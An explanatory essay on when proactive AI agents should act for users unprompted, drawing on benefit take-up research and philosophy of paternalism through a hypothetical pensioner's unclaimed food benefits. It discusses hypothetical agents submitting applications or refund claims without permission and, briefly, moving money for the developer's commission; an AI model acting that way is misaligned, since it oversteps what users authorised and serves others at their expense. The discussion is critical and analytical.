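# When proactive AI agents should act for people without being asked

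## What it means for an AI agent to act unasked

A proactive AI agent is a software assistant that can start work for its user without being asked. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write, answer questions and operate other software. The user connects the agent to accounts such as mail, a calendar or a bank. Most earlier assistants were reactive, meaning that they carried out a request the user typed and then waited for the next one. A proactive agent keeps reading the connected accounts between requests and looks for ways to help. It therefore has to decide whether to help at all, which a reactive assistant never does.

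Such agents reached the general public in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse to adults in the United States on 8 September. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), it can send an email, book travel and work on long projects such as setting up a business. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, agents that keep working in the background after the user closes the chat. On 21 October, Anthropic opened a waitlist for a research preview of Claude Duet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes an agent that brings the user whatever needs attention and checks before it acts. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan and to individual subscribers in Europe. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that Dots can send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the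 user lets them access.

### Which actions count

An unprompted action is something an agent does for a person who did not request it at the time. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity in nearly the same way, as anticipatory behaviour that aims to meet a user's needs without an explicit request. Both definitions are hard to apply because requests are nearly always incomplete. Somebody who asks for a train ticket to Leeds on Friday has not said which website to use, but it would be silly to call the agent's choice of website unprompted.

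Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the research, deal with this by defining proactivity relative to the instruction. On their definition an action is proactive if it meets four conditions:

- The agent introduces something that the instruction does not entail, such as a new need to address, a time to act, a subgoal, a question or a commitment to somebody outside.
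- The agent could have stayed silent, or done only what the user asked.
- The agent chose the action from its beliefs about the user's aims, the situation and the consequences.
- The action aims at a benefit that the user would endorse, or at the success of a shared task.

The choice of website fails the first condition, since buying a ticket entails buying it somewhere. A hotel room for Friday night passes.

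The definition excludes some things that look proactive. An alarm clock has nothing to decide, because its owner set both the act and the time the night before. A system whose rules require it to report an emergency cannot choose to stay silent. An unrequested advertisement would presumably fail the benefit requirement. The definition does include unrequested acts during requested work. Oh and colleagues describe an agent that, while fixing one error in a program at the user's request, finds and repairs a separate defect. The second repair is unprompted even if it is correct and welcome.

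The two papers differ on clarifying questions. Tang and colleagues count a question about a vague request as potentially proactive, because the agent could have guessed instead, while Oh and colleagues exclude such questions from their scope. The difference matters little for judging an agent's conduct, because a question takes some of the user's attention but changes nothing else.

### No instruction, a standing permission, a broad goal

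An agent that acts unprompted may still be guided by something its user said, though how much that covers varies widely. In a simple example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Suppose first that the user has given no instruction on the subject. They connected their mail so that the agent could track deliveries, and they have never mentioned prices. The agent can only infer that most people would like $300 back. The user agreed to let the agent read receipts, but not to let it write to the store.

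Now suppose the user once said, "Claim a price-match refund whenever a shop owes me one." This is a standing permission, which is consent given in advance to a class of actions. The claim is still unprompted, because the user did not ask for this refund and may not know it exists, but they have agreed to claims of this kind. Unlike the alarm clock, the agent must notice for itself that a refund may be due and judge whether the permission covers it.

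Knowing a user's preference does not give an agent standing permission to act on it. *The New Social Image* (2026), a paper on AI in the workplace, describes systems that act on preferences users have stated earlier, and notes that users are then more likely to understand why the system acted. That understanding is useful, but a user who once wrote "I hate overpaying" has not authorised anyone to claim a refund, even if the remark explains why a refund claim might please them. Tang and colleagues separate preference from permission in their formal model. The agent's estimate of what the user wants changes with every piece of evidence. Permission is a separate variable, a ledger of authorised actions, purposes and expiry dates that only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change.

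Finally, suppose the user said, "Help me spend less this year." The agent now has an instruction, and it infers that claiming the refund would help carry it out. Meta had this kind of use in mind for Muse. According to the company, as quoted by ABC News, Muse takes a goal from its user, draws up a plan and "then advances the work on its own". Claiming the refund would reduce spending, but on paper so would cancelling the gym membership, changing the electricity supplier or selling the television, and the user might be appalled by at least one of these. A user who sets a broad goal has said what they want, but not which actions the agent may take to achieve it. A goal broad enough to justify almost anything probably gives the agent little more authority than it would have with no instruction.

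### Levels of action

Whether an agent acts unasked is separate from how much it does on its own. Tang and colleagues point out that an agent can volunteer advice and do nothing further, or carry out an explicit order from start to finish without supervision. The first agent shows initiative but little autonomy, and the second shows the reverse.

Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels of action, adapting a scale that Isbell and Pierce proposed for computer interfaces in 2005. To *prepare* is to gather or organise material without presenting it or changing anything. To *suggest* is to present the work for the user's review. To *execute* is to act without further confirmation. The user may hear about an executed act while there is still time to object or only once it is over, and these situations are quite different for the user. Splitting *execute* into these two levels and adding the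 option of leaving the matter alone gives five levels.

| Level of action | What the agent does | The television refund |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leaves the matter alone, at least for now | Sees the lower price and takes no step |
| Prepare | Gathers or drafts material, shows nothing, changes nothing | Finds the receipt, reads the store's policy and drafts a claim |
| Suggest | Presents the work and waits for approval | Tells the user about the $300 and asks whether to send the claim |
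| Act unless stopped | Announces the act and goes ahead if nobody objects in time | Writes that it will send the claim at 6 p.m. tomorrow unless the user says no |
| Act and report | Acts first and tells the user afterwards | Sends the claim, then tells the user what it sent |

OpenAI's own version of the example stops at "suggest" until the user approves.

The levels are ordered by how much the user must do to prevent the act. At "suggest", the user doesn't have to do anything. At "act unless stopped", they have to see a message, understand it and answer before the deadline. At "act and report", they can only try to reverse the act afterward. This order does not rank the levels by harm. Tang and colleagues, who sort actions into staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, warn against reading this list as a ladder of autonomy, because a question uses up attention, a helpful draft can steer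 the choice it was supposed to inform, and an executed act may be hard to take back. An agent that does nothing can still step in later, but waiting can also harm the user, for example if a store's refund window closes in the meantime.

The right level of initiative also depends on more than the amount of money at stake. Oh and colleagues wrote a shopping scenario in which the price of a computer monitor falls from £150 to £135 after the purchase, so the buyer can claim £15 back. They wrote three versions of the buyer, each delegating a different amount of work to the agent. The most permissive buyer lets the agent place the original £160 order (monitor and cable) without asking, yet all three want to approve the £15 claim before it is sent. The researchers invented these preferences, so they are not evidence of what real shoppers want. But in a claim the agent makes assertions to a shop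 in the buyer's name, and somebody could reasonably care more about that than about the money. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026), an overview of research on how people use such systems, reports that real users typically want to keep control and prefer a low level of initiative at first, which can rise as they get used to the system.

### Defaults and opting out

"Suggest" and "act unless stopped" can offer the user the same two options, sending the refund claim or not sending it, but they differ in the default, which is what happens if the user makes no choice. A user who never answers gets no refund if the agent only suggests the claim, but gets one if the agent acts unless stopped. In the second case, a user who doesn't want the refund has to opt out, meaning refuse or leave something that applies unless they object.

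Silence is hard to interpret under either arrangement. The agent cannot distinguish a user who read the message and was content from one who never opened it or one who was in hospital that day. The designer still has to choose a default, because the agent will either act or not act when a user doesn't answer.

Defaults also determine whether a person has a proactive agent at all. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that when OpenAI launched Dots, the feature was off for large corporate customers until an administrator switched it on. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* in December that it would be on by default for them from 13 January. Administrators with a firm view can get the same result under either default. The change in default matters at companies where nobody gets round to deciding, and employees there may have had no part in the choice.

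### Why pensions and public benefits are useful evidence

Consumer agents of this kind are only months old, so nobody knows yet how years of unprompted action affect people's money or habits. The companies' own records will not easily settle the question, because they contain plenty of evidence about unwelcome help but very little about help that never came. Tang and colleagues explain that an agent that makes a bad suggestion sees the user reject it, but an agent that stays silent never finds out whether the user needed help.

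Institutions have acted for people unasked for decades, and researchers have measured the results. Under automatic enrolment, employers place new staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out, which is "act unless stopped" in the terms used above. Some American firms were doing this in the 1990s, and Britain began to require it of employers in 2012. Public agencies and charities do outreach: they contact people who have not applied for a benefit to inform them or help them apply. In both fields, researchers could compare the people an institution enrolled or contacted with similar people it left alone, a comparison group that an agent's records lack. They could count who joined, who left again, and how far outreach raised take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit.

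The pension evidence applies only partly to AI agents. A government or an employer applies one rule to many people, and anyone can read the rule, dispute it and check its average effect. An assistant uses private data to decide separately for each person. This might make it better than a rule, since it could notice that a particular worker has high-interest debts and should not be saving yet. But nobody else sees its reasoning, and a mistake about one user may not show up as part of a pattern. The pension results should apply best to choices that a company makes for all its users at once, such as whether the agent is on by default. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent has judged one person's circumstances correctly.

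### An assistant, a pensioner and an unclaimed benefit

Ruth, a hypothetical user, is 70 and has a low income. She has connected her mail and her bank account to an assistant so it can track her bills and appointments. From her pension, rent and letters, the assistant infers that she qualifies for food benefits. It finds no sign of a claim, so it infers that she has never made one. Ruth has not mentioned food benefits to the assistant.

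Either inference could be wrong. Savings at another bank, or a relative who shares her meals, might change whether she qualifies. SNAP, the main food programme in the United States, pays onto a separate card, so a bank statement with no benefit payments is weak evidence that she isn't already receiving them. Even if both inferences are right, she may not want the benefit. The assistant could act at any of the five levels, from leaving the matter alone to filing an application and telling her afterwards, though an application would send her private details to a government agency and make declarations in her name. What she has said before might help it choose. She may have said nothing relevant, told the assistant to apply for whatever she is entitled to, or asked it to help her make her money last.

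Whoever designs the assistant, or has to judge afterwards whether it did right by Ruth, needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Why has Ruth not applied? She may not know about the benefit, may have given up on the forms, or may have decided against it.
2. Would acting for her be paternalistic, that is, would it interfere with her choices, without her consent, for her own good?
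3. Has she consented, and does it count for anything that she would probably agree if someone asked her?
4. Should the assistant tell her about the benefit, help her apply, or apply for her?
5. When institutions make such choices automatically, do people end up better off?
6. What does it cost to act when she does not want it, and to hold back when she does?
7. Which permissions should the designer set, what notice should Ruth get, and how can she undo what the assistant has done?
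8. What does an act she never requested do to her trust in the assistant?
9. Given all that, should the assistant act, ask or leave it alone?

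## Finding out why the person has not asked

A person who could have something and has not asked for it is usually in one of four positions:

- They do not know that it exists, or that it applies to them.
- They know about it but cannot manage the process of getting it.
- They mean to get it and keep putting it off.
- They do not want it.

If Ruth does not know about food benefits, cannot manage the application or keeps putting it off, she would probably be glad to have them. That counts in favour of acting, but it does not give the assistant permission. If she does not want them, that counts against acting, because an assistant that applied anyway would reverse her decision, however large the benefit.

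Researchers who study unclaimed benefits sort people in a similar way. *Access to social rights* (Warin and Hamel, 2010) separates people who have never heard of a benefit, those who know about it but don't request it, and those who request it but don't receive it. It then divides the second group into people who chose not to request the benefit and people whom some constraint stopped. This last distinction is the hard one for an agent to make, because neither group has applied and the two look alike from outside.

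### What it costs to ask

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for what people go through when they deal with an institution. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. The Earned Income Tax Credit, for example, gives money to low-paid American workers through the tax system. In surveys that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 43% of eligible people did not know about it and 33% believed they did not qualify. About half of the eligible people who were not receiving SNAP also thought they were ineligible.

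Compliance costs are the forms, documents, interviews and renewals. In a survey of people not receiving SNAP, 40% stressed the paperwork and 37% mentioned the difficulty of finding time to apply around work or family. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's affairs. Fingerprinting applicants for food benefits, a procedure most people associate with criminal suspects, made them less likely to complete an application.

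Learning costs explain why people do not know, and compliance costs explain why some cannot manage. Compliance costs also explain much of the delay, because people give too much weight to effort in the present. As Moynihan and colleagues point out, they may avoid a burden today even when this costs them far more later. (Inertia of this kind is also familiar from pensions.)

Psychological burdens are harder to classify, since a dislike of being treated as a suspect could be an obstacle or a good reason to refuse. The evidence that they reduce take-up is also weaker. In one experiment, some letters about the tax credit stressed that many other people claimed it, and others presented it as a reward for hard work. Neither message raised take-up.

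### Whether hassle keeps out the people who need help least

If burdens account for most unclaimed benefits, a missing application is weak evidence that someone doesn't need the benefit. Economists have an older argument for treating it as strong evidence. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, proposed that hassle, which they called an ordeal, can sort applicants by need when officials cannot observe need directly. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. If applying reduces wellbeing by 11 units, the first person applies and comes out 89 ahead, while the second doesn't apply, and officials don't have to investigate either of them.

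On this view, Ruth's failure to apply is evidence that the money doesn't matter much to her, because if it did, she would have put up with the forms. An agent that removed the hassle would mostly bring in people with little to gain.

The argument fails if the hassle of applying is greater for the people who need help more. Suppose the person with 100 to gain reads poorly, so the forms are a burden of 120 units to her, while the person with 10 to gain is an accountant, for whom the burden is 5. Then only the accountant applies. Nichols and Zeckhauser recognised this, writing that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) showed that a version of the same model gives the opposite result if applying mainly takes mental effort, which is harder for people with low earning ability, rather than time, which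 is worth more to high earners.

*Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2022) tested the theory on free health insurance for poor adults in Massachusetts. Applicants first completed a six-page form, often with help from a social worker or medical staff. The state then wrote to approved applicants, telling them to choose an insurance plan by phone, post or online. At first, it chose a plan for anyone who had not replied within 14 days. It suspended this automatic enrolment at the start of its 2010 budget year to save money, and after that people who did not reply got no insurance. Shepard and Wagner compared the change in new enrolment with the change among people on somewhat higher incomes, who had to choose a plan themselves both before and after the suspension.

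New enrolment fell by 33%. The number of people choosing a plan for themselves did not change, so hardly anyone had deliberately left the choice to the state.

The people who dropped out partly fit the theory's prediction. Those the state had enrolled automatically were almost four years younger on average than those who chose a plan, and a third less likely to have a chronic illness. Their medical care cost $228 a month, compared with $408 for those who chose a plan. Shepard and Wagner estimated that the automatically enrolled group valued the insurance 28% less. But people in this group were also poorer, and more of them lived in deprived neighbourhoods. Without them, the average medical cost of a new member rose by about 15%.

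That rise points to a fact the original example left out, which is that healthy people gain less from insurance but also cost less to insure, so keeping them out saves little. Shepard and Wagner measure this with the ratio β = ρ × σ_C / σ_V. Here ρ is the correlation between the value of insuring a person and the cost of doing so, and σ_C and σ_V measure how widely cost and value vary from person to person. Leaving aside differences in cost that are unrelated to value, the gain from screening out low-value people shrinks by the fraction β. If β is 0, the theory holds in full. If β is above 1, hassle keeps out the people whose insurance is the best value for money. The estimates of β for Massachusetts often exceed 1.

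An assistant working for one person has less reason to consider what that person costs the state. A simpler estimate is more relevant to it, which is that a year of coverage was worth roughly $550 to $1,300 to the average person who had not replied. These people needed insurance less than other members did, but they still lost something valuable.

The reason they didn't reply can be worked out partly by elimination. They had all applied, so they presumably knew about the insurance and wanted it. Few members had other private insurance at the same time. They weren't overwhelmed by the choice of plans either, because about 34% didn't reply even where only one plan was offered. People were more likely not to reply if their address on file didn't match their medical records, or if they were moving from Medicaid, a public insurance programme that didn't require them to choose. Shepard and Wagner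 concluded that inattention and misunderstanding were the most likely causes.

The theory fits less well with Deshpande and Li's study of disability benefits. The US Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices that helped people apply but did not decide whether they were disabled enough to qualify. Deshpande and Li compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%, so an application was about 7% less likely to succeed. If the extra hassle had mainly discouraged weak claims, the success rate would have risen.

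Applications fell by only about 3% among people with the most severe and lasting conditions. They fell most, by 34%, among the kind of applicants whom officials reject at first and accept on appeal. The fall was 14% among people who had not finished high school and 5% among college graduates. Longer drives explained only 4% of the overall fall. Crowding at the remaining offices explained 54%, although the average wait there rose by less than five minutes.

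Hassle does sometimes sort people as Nichols and Zeckhauser expected. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia by Alatas and colleagues, in which requiring households to apply in person instead of enrolling them automatically mostly kept out richer households. They also cite an American food benefits trial in which help with applications brought in healthier people who qualified for smaller payments. The kind of hassle may explain some of the difference. Applying in person mainly takes time, while a disability claim requires medical records, detailed forms and often help from someone else. The food benefits trial fits this explanation less well, because those applications also involve a lot of paperwork.

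An agent should treat a missing application as weak evidence of low need, and as even weaker evidence if applying requires documents and persistence. Institutions sometimes make applying harder for reasons other than screening people by need. Massachusetts, for example, ended automatic enrolment to cut its spending.

### Considered reasons for refusing

Some people know what is on offer and could manage the forms, but have decided not to apply. In a survey that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 27% of people who were probably eligible for food benefits but not receiving them said they would not apply. Many did not want to depend on what they saw as government handouts. Many also did not want to be seen shopping with food stamps or to go to the welfare office. The survey dates from 2004, so the share may well be different now.

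Others object to the terms of the offer. *What Non-Demand Demands* (Warin, 2018) describes a French income supplement for low-paid workers. More than a third of those who did not claim it disagreed with it in principle, because they thought it made insecure work a social norm. Some French towns offered food hampers on condition that recipients helped to prepare them alongside other residents. About 80% of the intended recipients did not take them. Those who refused, most of them women, did not want the public exposure. These families were in serious difficulty, so an agent that judged only by need would have concluded that they wanted the food. Warin also found that some people leave a benefit unclaimed so that others can have it.

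People may also choose not to claim a benefit to protect their privacy, because they may have to answer questions about their sexual behaviour or the income of the people they live with. An agent that fills in the answers for them discloses just as much information.

People also fear having to pay the money back. *Financial stress by design* (Simonse, 2024) reports two experiments in which British participants ran an imaginary household that needed a benefit because its salary did not cover its costs. After six simulated months, some learned that they had to repay £1,500 of the benefit. In the first experiment, 35% of these participants then gave the benefit up, compared with 6% of those who had nothing to repay, even though only people who kept it could finish in credit and earn a bonus. In the second, 31% gave it up after a repayment demand, compared with 4% after a garage bill of the same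 size. The repayment itself apparently put them off, not just the loss of money. The bonus was only £1, so real households with more at stake might behave differently.

*Social security or insecurity?* (Simonse, Vanderveen and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 31 people in financially vulnerable households in two Dutch cities. The main things that kept them from claiming benefits were fear of having to repay the money and mistrust of government. One single mother, who had repaid €1,500 of child support at €150 a month, no longer claimed anything although she was eligible. These fears had some basis, since the Dutch tax office had wrongly accused around 30,000 households of childcare benefit fraud. In the United States, surveys by KFF, a health policy organisation, asked immigrant adults whether they had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care in the previous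 year so as not to draw attention to their own or a relative's immigration status. The share who said they had rose from 8% in 2023 to 12% in 2025.

It is debatable whether fear of this kind is a refusal or an obstacle. Warin and Hamel list fear of stigma among the constraints, which seems a fair description of the person's situation. But an agent deciding whether to apply should consider whether the reason would remain if the form took no effort. Paperwork and lack of time would no longer be reasons, but the risk of a repayment demand, the disclosure to an agency and the discomfort of taking public money still would be. The agent should therefore treat fear as a refusal, even if accurate information might later change the person's mind.

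People do not always separate their reasons for not asking. *Psychological barriers to take-up of healthcare and child support benefits*, a 2023 Dutch survey of 905 people, found that people's beliefs about whether they were eligible best explained whether they claimed. For healthcare benefits, exploratory analysis also linked those beliefs to fear of repayment, financial stress and stigma. Someone who writes "I don't think I'd qualify" may therefore be partly misinformed and partly afraid.

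### What an agent can observe and what it must guess

Shepard and Wagner had to estimate from mismatched postcodes whether letters had gone astray. An agent with access to someone's mail can often see whether a particular message arrived and whether the person opened it. It can also see searches, drafts, reminders and old correspondence. But it cannot see the person's motives, and most of the evidence it has is consistent with more than one motive.

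| What the agent can observe | Reason it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No trace of the benefit anywhere | Does not know | Decided against it years ago, or dealt with it on paper |
| An application abandoned twice at the same page | Cannot manage the process | Reached a question they did not want to answer |
| A reminder postponed week after week | Keeps putting it off | Has doubts about wanting it at all |
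| A past demand to repay a benefit | Does not want it, out of fear | Repaid without trouble and has not heard of this benefit |
| A message turning the benefit down | Does not want it | Was mistaken about the conditions, or has changed their mind |

The hardest case is when an agent finds no record of the person considering a benefit. The person may never have heard of it or may have settled the question long ago, and these call for opposite responses. Reading more of their mail may not show which is true.

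Surveys give the agent only a starting estimate. If the 27% figure still held, an agent that applied for food benefits for everyone who was probably eligible but not receiving them would go against the stated wishes of more than one in four of those people. The figure cannot show whether Ruth is one of them. Her own words are better evidence than any inference from her circumstances, and if she has said nothing, asking her will usually tell the agent more than further analysis.

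### Checking the agent's work is a burden too

An agent that completes a form replaces the work of filling it in with the work of checking it. Ruth's assistant could probably draft a SNAP application from her bank records in a minute, but she would then have to read it, work out where each figure came from and notice that it leaves out savings the assistant has never seen. Noticing what is missing from a completed form may well be harder than answering the question oneself. In Moynihan and colleagues' terms, these are learning and compliance costs, although they now come from software rather than a government office. She also faces a psychological cost if she signs declarations she only half understands and then worries about having to repay the money.

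The nearest parallel is Massachusetts, where about a third of the people the state approved did not name a plan, even though that was the only step left and an easy one. An agent that prepares everything and waits for approval leaves its user with a similar task. Some users will miss the message or won't realise that nothing happens until they answer. Answering on a phone is easier than posting a letter, so fewer people may fail to respond to an agent. But reminders alone may not be enough, because Massachusetts sent them periodically after it stopped enrolling people automatically, and enrolment stayed down.

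This is not a good reason to skip approval. In Massachusetts, the unanswered question was which free plan to join, and the state could do little harm by choosing for people. But Ruth's application for food benefits contains statements she is responsible for. Designers should still treat an approval step as a burden on the user, and expect it to be heaviest for people who already struggle with forms.

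### Why Ruth may not have applied

Ruth's assistant cannot tell from what it has seen so far why she has not applied for food benefits. The record would be empty if she didn't know about them, but also if she had turned them down before she connected her mail.

More evidence could change this. Suppose the assistant finds an application that she started in March and abandoned at the page requiring proof of rent. She knew about the benefit and wanted it enough to begin, so she resembles the people in Massachusetts more than the people who said in a survey that they would never apply. Finding her rent letter might be all the help she needs. If she had stopped at a question about who shares her meals, privacy would be a more likely explanation, and a better-drafted form would not help.

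Suppose a woman's calendar entry reading "food benefits form" has moved from one Friday to the next for eleven weeks. The obvious explanation is that she is putting it off. It would be rash to conclude that she has little need for the money, since people in Massachusetts failed to answer a letter about insurance worth hundreds of dollars to them.

But if there is an old letter demanding that she repay $900 of housing assistance, she may have stopped claiming to avoid another such demand. An assistant that guessed at her savings and applied would expose her to the same risk. If she has told her sister that she will not take food money from the government, that explains why she has not asked. If she added that she would lose the flat by claiming, she may be refusing because she has the rule wrong, and the assistant could offer to check it without applying for anything.

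If the assistant finds none of this, it has to ask her. It can ask whether she would like to hear about a benefit she may qualify for, so that she can say no without explaining herself. It doesn't need to ask why she has never claimed the benefit, which could sound like an accusation.

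## Judging whether the action would be paternalistic

Suppose Ruth's assistant sends in the food benefits application without asking her, because it is confident that she would be better off. Many people would call that paternalistic and mean it as a criticism. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition of paternalism, because some definitions cover almost any unrequested help and others cover very little.

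The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person if:

- The act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy.
- The person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for the act is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare, or promote their interests, values or good.

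Autonomy here means governing one's own life. An omission can also meet the conditions for paternalism, for example when a doctor keeps a diagnosis from a patient.

### Testing unprompted actions against the conditions

Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to define. Threats and lies clearly interfere, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to. He is less sure about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. Most unprompted actions are even further from the clear cases. Telling Ruth about the benefit gives her an option she may not have known about, and drafting an application changes nothing for her. But if the agent sends it, she no longer decides whether a government agency learns about her income, even though nobody has threatened or deceived her.

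*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that covers this case more easily, counting interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on their liberty. Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, defines the term more broadly still, as acting for another person's good without their consent. Claiming a $300 refund for someone without permission is paternalistic on that definition, even if they are delighted. Dworkin recommends choosing a definition to suit the problem. For AI agents, interference with decision-making seems the most useful test, because an agent rarely forces its user to do anything but can easily make a decision before the user has thought about it.

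The consent condition can be met even if Ruth does not object. If she is unaware of the act, she has neither consented nor refused, so the condition is met. It is not met if she has given a standing permission that covers the act.

The third condition concerns the agent's reasons for acting. An agent that holds back an email because it would expose a colleague's medical records interferes with its user, but for the colleague's sake, so the act is not paternalistic. Moving a user's money into a savings product because the agent's maker earns a commission is not paternalistic either, but a different and probably worse fault. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind report, lists favouring the developer at the user's expense among the ways an assistant can go wrong. Reasons are often mixed, and Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in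 this condition is too strict. A reviewer can check what the designers rewarded and who gains from the act, but cannot simply trust the agent's own account of its motive.

### Helping with a goal the person already has

Gabriel and colleagues imagine an assistant helping someone become a better long-distance runner. It suggests routes, offers encouragement and takes the goal into account when the runner asks about food. None of this is paternalistic, because the runner can ignore all of it. If the assistant refused to order a pizza, it would be interfering, even though it was serving the runner's own goal, because the runner has not handed over the decision about what to have for dinner.

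*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) takes a more permissive view of such interference. It treats paternalism towards a competent adult as unethical without a justification, but accepts it as a form of assistance when the helper knows that the person's conduct has drifted from their own goals. The paper expects these cases to be rare, and an agent that infers goals from somebody's inbox would find it hard to meet the knowledge requirement. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes DAWN, a system that acts on motives it has inferred from a user's behaviour. Its developers list paternalism among the risks, partly because AI systems often sound authoritative, which hides how much of their output is judgement. One remedy they propose is to let users edit the system's suggestions.

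Developers also write principles against paternalism into the documents that set out how a model should behave. Under one such principle, in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should make risks clear and then respect the user's choice, because users have to live with the consequences. The model should also err towards being more helpful. Although these instructions are compatible when a user has asked for something and the danger is that the model will refuse or lecture, they can conflict when nobody has asked, because an agent that errs towards helping will act more often, and each action may settle something the user would have liked to decide.

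### Whether the choice is voluntary, and whether the mistake is about facts

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. *Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) defines soft paternalism as the doctrine that paternalism can be justifiable only when the person's choice of action was not substantially voluntary. In the standard example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander cannot warn him because they do not share a language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. Pope argues that Feinberg stretched the soft category to cover interference that is actually hard paternalism.

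An AI assistant can nearly always send its user a message in a language they read, so it will rarely be in the bystander's position. The closest equivalent may be a bank transfer that looks like a scam and would go through in seconds. Holding the transfer while asking "Do you know this person?" is soft paternalism, but continuing to hold it after the user has understood the warning and said yes is hard paternalism.

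Paternalism can also be weak or strong, depending on what it corrects. Weak paternalism interferes only with the means people choose, when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, while strong paternalism overrides the ends themselves. In Dworkin's example, a weak paternalist would restrain a man who jumps from a window because he mistakenly believes he will float to the ground. If the man instead jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, he isn't mistaken about the facts, and only a strong paternalist would say that his values justify stopping him.

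If Ruth refuses food benefits because she believes she would lose her flat by claiming them, she may have a fact wrong, and telling her the rule would be enough. If she refuses because she does not want to take money from the government, she is stating what matters to her. An assistant that applied anyway, because it thought pride was not worth going hungry for, would be overriding that. Fear of a repayment demand involves both kinds of reason, since it depends on how likely she thinks the demand is and how bad she thinks it would be. The assistant can correct only her estimate of how likely it is.

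Some paternalism may still be right. Its defenders argue that it does more good than harm, that it protects a person's later freedom, or that people would agree to it if they understood their own weaknesses, as they might agree to compulsory seat belts. Followers of Kant often reject it altogether. Mill held that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind bears the burden of proof. That seems a sensible starting point for an AI agent too.

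### Steering people towards what they would choose

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have argued since 2003 for what they call libertarian paternalism, the view that institutions can improve people's choices without taking any away. Psychologists have found that people make predictable mistakes, such as putting off anything that requires a sacrifice today. Any arrangement of options also influences what people choose. For example, a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, where people are more likely to take it. They therefore argue that whoever arranges the options should do it in the way that makes people better off "as judged by themselves", while keeping every option available and easy to choose. They call a feature that steers people in this way a nudge.

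In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein distinguishes educative nudges, such as a reminder that a bill is due, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan. A message at the "suggest" level is mainly educative. "Act unless stopped" is architectural, and works in large part because people tend to leave things as they are. "Act and report" is hard to call a nudge, because the user learns of the choice only after the agent has made it.

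Many nudges, such as warning labels, are not paternalistic by Dworkin's definition because they don't interfere with anyone. He remarks that Thaler and Sunstein could call their view "libertarian benevolence" instead of "libertarian paternalism" without losing anything important.

The claim that some influence is unavoidable applies only partly to agents. A company has to decide whether its agent is on or off by default, just as an employer has to decide what happens to staff who never return the pension form. But an agent doesn't have to try to influence whether its user wears a coat or lowers their cholesterol.

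### Objections to steering, and some replies

The economist Robert Sugden objects that people may have no settled preferences for the steering to serve, and *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) sets out the difficulty. Thaler and Sunstein judge choices against a person's "purified" preferences, the ones they would have without the errors. Yet behavioural economists, whose work Thaler and Sunstein rely on, find that people do not have a stable ranking of their options. For example, more patients choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Both descriptions are accurate, so correcting errors of fact does not reveal which choice is the patient's real one.

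Hausman still tries to justify paternalistic nudges, but by a different standard. The objection is also weaker for some choices than for others. Almost everyone wants to avoid a late fee, however an assistant words the question. But if a user's answer changes from month to month, an agent has much weaker grounds for claiming to know what the user "really" wants.

Another objection is that whoever steers a person's choice may not know what that person prefers. *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* gives the usual version, that officials make more mistakes than individuals because they lack the information individuals have. The objection is weaker for an agent that reads someone's mail and bank statements, because it knows more about that person than an official would. Even so, Ruth's assistant cannot see her savings at another bank.

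An agent may not know whether a user would welcome a reminder. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) collects evidence that people react very differently to well-meant information. Home energy reports save people money on average, and the average household would pay to receive them, but some households would pay not to. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. An agent that counted only average changes in behaviour would miss who changed their behaviour and whether people wanted the information.

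The objection that steering can bypass reasoning is harder to answer. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, compare a driver whom the law forces to wear a seat belt with a person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has at least chosen to comply, from a limited set of options, whereas the other person has lost some control over his own evaluations. To the extent that shaping people's choices reduces this control, Hausman and Welch find it "alarmingly intrusive", even when it is for their own good. Defaults face a version of this complaint if they work because people do not get round to objecting.

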